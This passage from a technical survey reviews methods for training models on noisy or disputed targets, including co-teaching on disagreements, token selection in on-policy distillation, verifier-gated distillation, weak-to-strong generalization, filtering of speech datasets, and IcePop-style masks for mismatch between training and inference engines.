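Here μ is the share of labels flipped at random, w* is a set of weights that classifies every example correctly with a fixed margin, and K is the length of the longer of the two starting weight vectors. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplies the bound by 2.8, and flipping 40% multiplies it by 25.

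The bound shows that the updates stop, but the networks can still be wrong when they do. If both networks start with the same mistake, they never differ on it, so nothing corrects it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz construct a case in which each example depends on a separate weight. In this case, two randomly started networks share a mistake on about a quarter of the examples, and with high probability the final error is at least 12.5% even if every label is correct. They therefore recommend training both networks in the ordinary way first, then updating only on disagreements.

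They tested this on 13,233 photographs of faces, with gender labels that an online service guessed from each person's name. Both networks trained normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 25,000 only on examples where their predictions disagreed. With the noisier of two sets of labels, the first network's final accuracy, averaged over men and women, was 92.2%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training. With the cleaner set, the figures were 93.7% and 92.8%. Ordinary training on the noisier labels had reached 92.2% before its accuracy fell, so much of the benefit came from avoiding the late decline that the argument predicts.

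The improvement was almost entirely on photographs of women, where final accuracy rose from 83.3% to 89.7%. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had labelled people with unrecognised names as male, so the rule helped even though the labelling errors were not random and were mostly women labelled as male.

The method does nothing to make the labels it trains on more accurate, and in practice the labels on disputed examples are probably wrong more often than average. In the earlier collection of bird photographs, the labels were wrong on 15% of the easy photographs and 40% of the hard ones. Two networks that are each wrong on 5% of the easy photographs and 30% of the hard ones would disagree on about 178 photographs, more than half of them hard. About 29% of those 178 would have wrong labels, compared with 20% of the whole collection.

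### Tokens where a student and its teacher diverge

The idea returned in 2026 in work on language models. On-policy distillation works like the self-distillation audited earlier, with a teacher scoring the student's own solution token by token, except that the teacher is a separate, stronger model without the answer in its prompt. The loss at each token is a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

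δ = Σ P_S(v) log( P_S(v) / P_T(v) )

The sum runs over every possible token v, and P_S and P_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The disagreement is therefore the loss. Where the two models match, δ is zero and the student learns nothing. A mask that removed the largest disagreements would remove most of the training signal.

*TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens by this divergence and by the student's entropy, which is high when the student is unsure what comes next. On 40% to 47% of tokens, the student is confident and the teacher agrees. On another 3% to 15%, the student is confident but the teacher strongly disagrees. Selecting tokens by entropy alone can't separate these two groups.

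In one example, a student adds 16 + 72 + 72 + 36 + 4 and writes 190, giving the final 0 a probability of 91%. The teacher gives that 0 a probability of 3% and puts more probability on a 6, which would make the number 196. The correct sum is 200, but 196 is the sum of the first four terms, so a solution could still add the 4 and reach 200.

To find such tokens, Xu and colleagues scale the student's entropy to lie between 0 and 1, then multiply the divergence by one minus that value. For this ranking they use the divergence with the teacher's probabilities first, which is more sensitive to answers the student has nearly ruled out. They also propose a combined score, h + δ − hδ, where h is the entropy and δ is the divergence, both scaled. This score is high if either quantity is high. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The AIME tests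 are competition papers of 30 problems each.

| Tokens used in training | Share | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 76.7 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| Student most uncertain | 10% | 70.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 |
| Largest divergence | 10% | 74.3 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| Confident student, large divergence | 10% | 76.1 | 21.5 | 17.1 |
| Highest combined score | 50% | 79.1 | 25.7 | 21.9 |
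| Lowest combined score | 50% | 72.3 | 15.5 | 12.8 |

Training on a tenth of the tokens, chosen for confident disagreement, nearly matched training on all of them on two of the three tests. Selecting by divergence alone did worse, so the size of a disagreement isn't enough to show how useful it is. The last two rows are the most convincing, because both runs used the same number of tokens and the gap between them on MATH-500 was 6.8 points. The gaps for two other pairs of models were 5.9 and 7.3 points.

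The comparison at 10% has no control trained on a random tenth of the tokens, which might also have come close to the full result. Training on confident disagreements had a clearer advantage on a travel-planning benchmark, where a wrong early commitment can ruin the whole plan. Training on the top 20% of tokens scored 12.6 with one teacher and 13.6 with a larger one, while training on all tokens scored 11.7 and 12.8.

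Xu and colleagues also derive the ideal weight for each token. With a gradient g, a learning rate η and a loss whose curvature is at most β, the weight that most reduces the expected loss is approximately

w = φ / (ηβM)

where φ measures how well g lines up with the direction that improves the model overall, and M is the average squared length of g. A large disagreement usually produces a long gradient, which increases M. It deserves a large weight only if φ is large too. Nobody can calculate φ exactly during training, so methods need a substitute for it.

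In *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish learnable disagreements from incompatible ones. A disagreement is learnable if the teacher's preferred tokens are among the student's 16 most likely tokens, because the student then only has to adjust probabilities among tokens it already ranks highly. It is incompatible if the teacher's probability falls mostly on other tokens. Their teachability score multiplies the scaled divergence by the teacher's total probability on the student's 16 tokens, which is also scaled.

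To test it, Wang and colleagues saved partial solutions the student had written and measured how much closer the student moved to the teacher on those same texts after training. Learnable disagreement predicted about twice as much improvement as incompatible disagreement. They then trained on about 3% of the tokens, chosen in different ways. Choosing tokens by teachability reduced the divergence by 0.047, compared with 0.033 for divergence alone, 0.023 for the combined score from *TIP* and 0.021 for random selection. Choosing only confident disagreements reduced it by 0.010, less than random selection did.

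That last result conflicts with the idea that confident disagreements carry the most signal per token. However, one study measures how closely the model matches the teacher on saved text, while the other measures how many problems it solves. Correcting a few decisive tokens might improve answers without reducing the average divergence much.

Teachability has a smaller advantage on actual benchmarks. The table gives the average score on six tests when each of the two methods selects 10% of tokens.

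| Teacher and student | Untrained | All tokens | Combined score | Teachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 1.7B | 40.77 | 42.37 | 43.05 | 44.89 |
| Qwen3 8B, 4B | 52.98 | 53.71 | 56.81 | 56.87 |
| Qwen3 14B, 4B | 52.98 | 54.64 | 53.62 | 54.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B, Qwen2.5 3B | 29.98 | 28.76 | 28.11 | 30.62 |

In the last row, distillation on all the tokens made the student worse than no training, as incompatible disagreement would. In the second row, the two selection methods are practically tied. Each figure comes from testing one trained model five times, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

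Wang and colleagues write that training on 5% of the tokens often beats training on all of them. They tested 5% on two of the pairs. With the 8B teacher, selecting tokens by teachability scored 57.35, compared with 53.71 for all tokens, but with the 14B teacher it scored 53.58, compared with 54.64. Selecting 5% by entropy scored 56.95 with the 8B teacher, so most of the gain with that teacher came from training on fewer tokens or from something else the selection methods have in common.

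### A verifier that settles the dispute

Neither selection method checks whether the teacher is right. The teacher's uncertainty is little help here, as it was in the earlier audit of teacher tokens. Xu and colleagues found it close to zero nearly everywhere. But for maths and code, a program can check the final answer, and several methods use this check as a third signal.

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each complete solution. The student writes several solutions to a problem, and a solution counts as good if its reward is above the average for that problem. The method compares the total log-probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the solution.

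| | Teacher finds it likelier than the student does | Teacher finds it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Good solution | Distil | Ignore |
| Other solution | Ignore | Distil |

Training on the top-right case would push the student away from a solution that works. In the bottom-left case, the teacher favours a failed solution, so its predictions can't indicate what went wrong.

A 1.5B student distilled from a 14B teacher, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, averaged 50.90 on six benchmarks with plain distillation and 53.74 with the gate, compared with 45.59 before distillation. Its instruction-following score fell from 52.24 to 46.08 with plain distillation and to 48.68 with the gate.

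When every solution to a problem is correct, the gate wrongly counts them all as failures because none is above average. The method then distils precisely those to which the teacher assigns low probability. The gate also treats successes and failures unequally. On average over the student's own solutions, the student's log-probability is at least as high as the teacher's, because the average difference is the KL divergence, which is never negative. Most good solutions therefore probably land in the top-right case, and the gate's main effect may be to stop distillation on the student's successes.

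AllSpark's *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) repeated the test with newer students of 4 and 35 billion parameters. The gate raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 54.57 to 56.29 for the smaller student, but lowered it from 62.44 to 62.06 for the larger one.

In AllSpark's alternative, the teacher attempts each problem three times, and the student distils from it on that problem only if at least two attempts are right. Otherwise, the student learns from the verifier alone through reinforcement learning, which makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The two students scored 56.67 and 63.53, both better than with plain distillation. The extra attempts mostly use time when the teacher's computers would be idle, and in one comparison they lengthened each training step by 5.9%.

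Verification matters because a teacher can be confident and wrong. On problems where the teacher got fewer than half of ten attempts right, its most confident attempt was wrong 84% of the time for code and 61% for maths. But a strict check also drops useful teaching. When AllSpark required all five attempts to be right, the score on one maths competition was 52.0, below the 54.3 for plain distillation. Requiring three of the five gave 58.0.

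AllSpark also compared dropping the rejected problems to replacing the teacher's signal with reinforcement learning. The first two rows of the table show averages over three maths tests, and the last two show averages over seven tests after training on maths, code and instruction-following together.

| Student and training | No check | Rejected problems dropped | Signal replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
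| 4B, maths | 62.20 | 63.52 | 64.67 |
| 35B, maths | 71.60 | 71.67 | 72.27 |
| 4B, three subjects | 53.40 | 54.97 | 54.54 |
| 35B, three subjects | 60.99 | 61.78 | 61.94 |

Dropping the signal never lowered the average. In ManyDepth, by contrast, masking without a replacement target did more harm than keeping the bad loss. Here, a dropped problem is missing from the training set, but the student still learns the same skills from the other problems. Replacing the signal helped with maths but gave mixed results with three subjects, and most of the differences are small.

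### Answering the discarded questions again

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The strong models usually did better than their supervisors, but they also learned some of the supervisors' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then added a loss that rewards the strong student model for confidence in its own prediction, even when that prediction contradicts the label. They measured how far the student closed the performance gap between its weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the new loss raised the median share of the gap closed across 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed less with its supervisor, mainly because it copied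 fewer mistakes. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, whose own predictions have less of an advantage over their supervisors' labels.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, mask out some training questions and later reuse them. A weak model answers each maths question ten times, and the method keeps a question only if enough of the answers match. A strong model trains on the kept questions and then answers the discarded ones ten times each. The method again keeps only the consistent answers, adds them to the first set and trains the original strong model on the combined set.

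The reuse is meant to correct a bias towards easy questions. In a collection graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66. Counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%.

| Student and test | Weak model's labels, unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered, with discarded questions answered again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
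| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH-500 | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Filtering produced most of the improvement. Reusing the discarded questions added another 1.2 and 1.8 points on GSM8K, but only 0.6 points (three questions) on MATH-500. Shi and colleagues report the best result over several thresholds, which probably overstates the small gains.

The new answers also needed filtering. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, adding only the consistent ones raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the first filter's threshold. Adding all of them left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.2 points. So the discarded questions helped only with better answers, and the strong model could produce those for only some of the questions.

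### Leaving the wrong rewards in

The last alternative is to do nothing about the errors. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied reinforcement learning on medical, legal and financial questions. No program can check the answers to these questions, so a language model decides whether each answer meets each criterion on a list, and the training reward is a weighted sum of its decisions. Plesner and colleagues trained students with up to twelve such verifiers and then had three stronger models grade the results.

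Verifiers that agreed more with the strong graders didn't reliably produce better students. On one medical test, a student trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46 and one trained with GPT-oss-20B scored 0.37, although GPT-oss-20B agreed more with the graders. A student trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive verifier, scored 0.45. Across all the tests, Gemma's students scored on average one point out of 100 below the best ones, and grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than with the strong graders.

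These experiments show that training tolerates many errors. They don't show whether filtering out those errors would help, because no run compared filtered rewards with unfiltered ones. They also don't show that every verifier is good enough to train with. The weakest one left the smallest student well below its untrained score, and another agreed with the graders reasonably well but still produced collapsed students.

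Plesner and colleagues also cite their earlier coding experiments, in which reversing up to 20% of rewards at random lowered the score by only about one point. Random errors multiply the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong solution by 1 − 2μ, the same quantity as in Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's bound. At 20%, the difference is still 0.6 of its original size, and right solutions still earn more on average. As with labels, consistent errors are more dangerous, because a verifier that always rewards long answers teaches the student to write them.

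### When the two rules conflict

Suppose the target is wrong with probability e and the model in training with probability f, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the target are

(1 − e)f / [e(1 − f)]

The odds exceed 1 whenever f is larger than e. A disputed target is then more likely to correct the model than to mislead it, so training on the disagreement makes sense. If the model is more accurate than its targets, ignoring the disagreement is better. The table applies the formula to three earlier cases, treating word error rates as probabilities, which is only roughly right.

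| Case | Target's error rate | Model's error rate | Odds that the target is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television captions, 1997 | 15.7% | 62.2% | 8.8 to 1 |
| Scottish Parliament subtitles | 55% | 30% | 1 to 2.9 |
| Two-label photographs, late in training | 20% | 2% | 1 to 12 |

Witbrock and Hauptmann's rule discarded captions that the recogniser disagreed with, even though those captions were right about nine times out of ten. They could have taught the recogniser the most, although it would first have needed to match each one to its stretch of audio. The Scottish subtitles are the opposite case, and training on all of them made the recogniser worse.

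Early in training, the model is usually less accurate than its targets, so masking the loss where they disagree removes mostly useful corrections. Later, the model may become more accurate than its targets overall, though it can still be less accurate on rare cases.

The two rules conflict most when the model checks its own targets, as the caption recogniser did, because every target that passes is one the model already predicts. A separate checker lets both rules apply, because it can remove targets that are probably wrong and training can then concentrate on the remaining ones the model gets wrong. AllSpark's method does this by dropping problems the teacher can't solve, and its distillation loss on the rest is largest where student and teacher disagree.

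A verifier makes the odds less important because it tests individual answers. It can also find mistakes that the teacher and student share, where the distillation loss is close to zero. Reinforcement learning from the verifier can still correct these mistakes if at least one of the student's attempts at the problem succeeds.

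## What large training runs report

Most of the experiments so far compared training runs that differed in one respect, such as whether they used a mask. A group that trains on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, or trains a model with a trillion parameters, can rarely afford a second run with one setting changed. It usually publishes the filtering rule, the share of the data it removed and the scores of the finished system. These figures don't show whether the system would have been worse without the rule.

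### Granary's million hours

Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) describe *Granary*, a speech collection in 25 European languages built mainly by NVIDIA. They transcribed 1.06 million hours of audio, almost all of it with Whisper, and kept 643,000 hours, or 61%.

| Source | Hours before | Hours kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODAS (YouTube) | 363,500 | 192,200 | 53% |
| YouTube-Commons | 255,300 | 122,500 | 48% |
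| MOSEL (parliamentary speeches and audiobooks) | 440,700 | 328,600 | 75% |

This pattern could arise because YouTube audio is messier than audiobooks, or because the filters wrongly reject good YouTube clips more often. Only about 20% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian hours in YODAS passed the filters, which Koluguri and colleagues attribute to wrong language labels in the source.

Few of the steps that clean the transcripts compare two predictions:

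| Step | What it checks | Compares two predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Whisper's guess at the language against the expected one | Yes |
| Invented text | Repeated phrases, overlong words, stock phrases Whisper often invents | No |
| Character rate | Whether the text is too long or too short for the audio | No |
| Character set | Symbols outside the 25 languages' alphabets | No |
| Punctuation | A language model's punctuated version against Whisper's text | Yes, but drops nothing |

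The language check can catch a mislabelled video, but not a fluent, wrong sentence in the right language. In the last step, the language model Qwen adds punctuation and capitals to Whisper's text. If Qwen's version differs by more than 5% of characters, the pipeline keeps Whisper's. Granary is therefore cleaned mostly by rules applied to single transcripts. The YouTube sources came with captions that could have served as a check, as existing transcripts did for Distil-Whisper's 10% threshold, but Koluguri and colleagues considered the captions unreliable and replaced them.

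A recogniser trained on 14,000 hours of English parliamentary speech from Granary did about as well as one trained on MOSEL's 23,500 filtered hours from the same source. Their average error rates on a public leaderboard's datasets were 12.57% and 12.68%, respectively. The Granary recogniser did about 10% better, in relative terms, on one particularly reliable test.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, because Granary also divided the audio differently and transcribed it again, which restored passages that the older transcripts had cut off. A run on the new transcripts without filtering, or on a random 14,000 hours of them, would have separated the two effects. The smaller dataset didn't shorten training. Both runs lasted 80,000 steps, with about ten hours of audio per step, so the recogniser went through the Granary data about 57 times and the MOSEL data about 34 times.

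### Ignoring a fixed tenth of every picture

In *Depth Anything V2*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) used a rule that needs no threshold. They trained a very large depth network on 595,000 computer-generated images with exact depths, had it label 62 million real photographs, and trained students of several sizes on those labels. They ignored the 10% of each photograph where the student's loss was largest, because the labels there might be wrong.

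The loss measures how far the student is from the teacher, so this is a disagreement mask whose threshold changes with each picture. These networks predict depth only up to an unknown scale and offset, so a threshold in metres would be meaningless, but a ranking within one picture still works. The mask also keeps 90% of each picture from the first step to the last, so a student that has learned nothing yet doesn't lose most of its training data, unlike the untrained bird classifier, and it can't avoid the loss by disagreeing everywhere.

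The rule removes a tenth of every picture from the loss, however much of it is mislabelled. If the teacher is wrong on 2% of a picture, the mask removes at least 8% that was right. If the teacher misplaces a cloudy sky that fills 40% of a landscape, at least 30% of the picture stays in training with wrong depths. Yang and colleagues show their largest network getting a sky wrong, and explain that the synthetic images contained too few kinds of sky.

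The rule also relies on the largest losses marking the teacher's mistakes. A small student will have trouble with chair legs and the edges of leaves, the details that Yang and colleagues switched to synthetic images to capture, so the ignored tenth probably includes some of the best labels. If the teacher consistently misplaces skies, the student can learn to do the same, and the mask then moves to other pixels as the loss on the skies falls.

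Yang and colleagues took the 10% figure from the first version of Depth Anything. The share is fixed in advance, so it doesn't measure how good the labels were.

Depth Anything V2 handled disagreement more cautiously in building its test set than in training. Four depth models judged which of two points in a photograph was closer, and a person decided whenever the models disagreed. Because all four could be wrong together, people also picked out difficult pairs by hand.

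### Two computations of one model

Large systems that train language models by reinforcement learning use two programs. A fast inference engine writes the answers, and a training engine then recomputes each token's probability to adjust the model. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their sums differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

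The gap is wider in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a layer picks. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two engines on a model with 24 such layers and found that they picked the same experts in every layer for only 8% of tokens.

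IcePop is a mask for this gap. The Ling Team (2025), in *Every Step Evolves*, used it to train Ring-1T, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. For each token, let k be the probability from the training engine divided by the probability from the inference engine. The token's weight in the loss is

weight = k if 0.5 ≤ k ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying by k corrects for how the tokens were chosen. If the training engine assigns a token twice the probability that the generating engine did, the token turns up half as often as it should, so it counts double. The mask then drops tokens for which this correction would be extreme.

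Both probabilities come from the same model, so they are not independent predictions. If the model has learned a false fact, both engines give the false token nearly the same high probability, and k is close to 1. The shared-error rate for such mistakes is therefore also close to 1. This isn't a flaw in IcePop, because it only removes tokens whose weight in the update is unreliable and relies on the reward to score whether an answer is right.

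IcePop's developers reported dropping 0.1–0.2% of tokens and found that a narrower range of allowed disagreement made training unstable. Yu and colleagues used the same range as Ring-1T on a much smaller model and dropped 3.6%. The share was below 1% early in training and rose as the model's predictions became more confident. The share dropped in one run is therefore a poor guide to the share in another.

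The Ling Team compared final scores only on a smaller model, Ring-mini-2.0. IcePop raised that model's score on a maths competition from 63% by more than 14%, and finished about 6% ahead of a method that caps k instead of dropping tokens. For Ring-1T, the evidence is a set of training curves, in which the gradients and the gap between the engines grew rapidly under the standard method and settled down after the switch to IcePop.

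Small gradients are weak evidence of better learning, because removing tokens can shrink the gradient by itself. Yu and colleagues also tested a mask that drops a whole answer when the product of its tokens' ratios falls outside a set range. It dropped 95% of the answers and had the smallest gradients of any method, but its final score was about the same as with no correction (31.2 against 31.0).

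### IcePop with and without the mask

Yu and colleagues also ran the comparison that would be too expensive for a trillion-parameter model. They trained three smaller mixture-of-experts models on school-level maths problems, three times for each method. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | No correction | Weighted by k, no mask | IcePop | Confidence-based cap |
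|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 28.9 | 31.0 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.2 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 67.8 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

The fourth and fifth columns differ only in the mask. Dropping the extreme tokens added 1.7, 1.3 and 0.3 points. Repeated runs typically varied by half a point to a point, so the first two gains are probably real and the third could be luck.

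The last column is Yu and colleagues' method, which keeps every token but limits its weight to 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability. They tuned this method on the first model and left the others at their default settings, which favours it. Their reason for it is persuasive, though. They found that the engines' disagreement, measured in odds, is about the same size for confident and unconfident tokens, but changes k much more for unconfident ones. Suppose the odds differ by a factor of seven. If p is 0.1, then k is 6.4 and IcePop drops the token. If p is 0.99, then k is only 1.06 and IcePop keeps it. A fixed range for k therefore affects almost only the tokens the model is unsure about, which are the ones it has the most to learn from.

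This may also explain why narrow ranges are dangerous. When Yu and colleagues capped k at 1.13 instead of 2, the first model's average score fell from 31.4 to 8.9, far below its score before training. Their own method limited nearly as many tokens (3.8% against 4.3%) without this damage, so which tokens were limited mattered more than how many.

### A 22% that was mostly rounding

KPop, a later mask from IcePop's developers, measures the gap with a KL divergence instead of a ratio. With q as the inference engine's probability, it computes

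p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the same expression with p and q exchanged, and it drops the token if either exceeds a threshold. The training software that Yu and colleagues used reported that KPop was acting on 22% of tokens.

Most of those tokens had no real conflict. Computers store these probabilities with limited precision, so a value very close to 1 becomes exactly 1. When that happens in both engines, the second term becomes 0 × log(0/0), an undefined result, which the software counted as too large. This happened on 16.5% of the logged tokens, where the two engines agreed perfectly. On another 2.8%, only one probability had rounded to 1, which made the divergence infinite. Only 0.45% had a finite divergence above the threshold, and the mask dropped the same share when Yu and colleagues repeated the calculation with higher precision.

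The comparison itself produced this disagreement. It probably harmed the model less than you would expect from the 22%, since a token that already has a probability of 1 can't become more likely and hardly contributes to the gradient. But as a measure of the mismatch, 22% was about fifty times too high. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the corrected version scored 33.5 on the first model, slightly below IcePop.

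Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *HunyuanOCR-1.5*, also used one of these masks, IcePop, to train a small model that reads text in images. They divide the loss by the number of tokens that pass the mask, and skip the update if none do. Their description of the method doesn't give the share of tokens dropped, but that share may have been tiny if the model has no experts. In one such model, Yu and colleagues found that the odds from the two engines differed by a factor of two or more on only about one token in a thousand, and IcePop can't drop a token unless they differ at least that much.

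### The silence that filters remove

The filters in speech projects raise a different problem, because Whisper often outputs text when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper-large-v3 produced words for 62% of 42 clips of room tone and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without speech.

Projects such as Distil-Whisper and Granary filter such invented text out of the student's training data. Zolkepli argues that this removes the examples but doesn't stop the student from inventing text itself. The student trains only on audio that the teacher transcribed well, so it almost never gets a clip whose correct transcript is empty, and training doesn't teach it to output nothing.

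The missing examples are a gap, but the filter is only partly responsible. A clip without speech reaches the filter with a sentence the teacher invented as its target. Rejecting that target is correct, because keeping it would train the student to write "thank you for watching" over music. The student can learn to write nothing from the same clip paired with an empty transcript. Similarly, in ManyDepth, dropping the bad loss on moving cars did harm until the method supplied a better target.

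Speech projects also remove most silence before any filter runs, by cutting their audio to the parts where people talk. Zolkepli found that Whisper failed on 0.41% of GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos cut in this way, and on 54.7% of AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube audio. Koluguri and colleagues also ran a speech detector before transcribing.

Zolkepli tested three original Whispers and two versions adapted to Malay. None of the tests compared students trained with and without a filter, so the claim that students of filtered data inherit the habit of inventing words is untested. The Distil-Whisper results are some evidence against it, because the student invented fewer words than its teacher on long recordings, though those recordings contained speech. Distil-Whisper's threshold trials also make the evidence for the benefit of filtering ordinary speech stronger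 than the evidence for the harm on silence.

A project can meet both aims by filtering its transcripts and adding silent clips with empty transcripts. Zolkepli reports that Canary-1B-v2, a recogniser trained on Granary, was also trained on non-speech audio. Its average error rate across its 25 languages is 8.1%, compared with 9.9% for Whisper-large-v3.

Adding silence also has a drawback. Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper on a mixture of clips, 77% of which had empty transcripts, then repeated the run with 22,845 extra clips of a synthetic voice actually saying the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The table shows one of 33 such pairs.

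| Model | Writes words on real audio without speech | Recovers the phrases when spoken | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 30.5% |
| Mostly silent clips | 15.0% | 51.1% | 68.0% |
| The same, plus spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 39.8% |

The model trained mostly on silence produced less text partly by ignoring speech. The spoken phrases corrected this. Across the 33 pairs, they raised the recovery rate in 32 and reduced invented words in 31. But every fine-tuned model still had a higher error rate across the 58 languages than the original Whisper.

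Neither a list of stock phrases nor silence alone is enough to distinguish an invented "Thank you very much" from a spoken one, so Granary's filter presumably discards some short clips in which someone really said thanks.

Zolkepli found some of the silent training clips by comparing two models. When Whisper transcribed words but a separate speech detector found no voice, Zolkepli added the clip to the collection with an empty transcript. Ignoring the loss where the two models disagreed would have discarded these clips. However, if the detector misses a faint voice, the empty transcript trains the recogniser to ignore faint voices.
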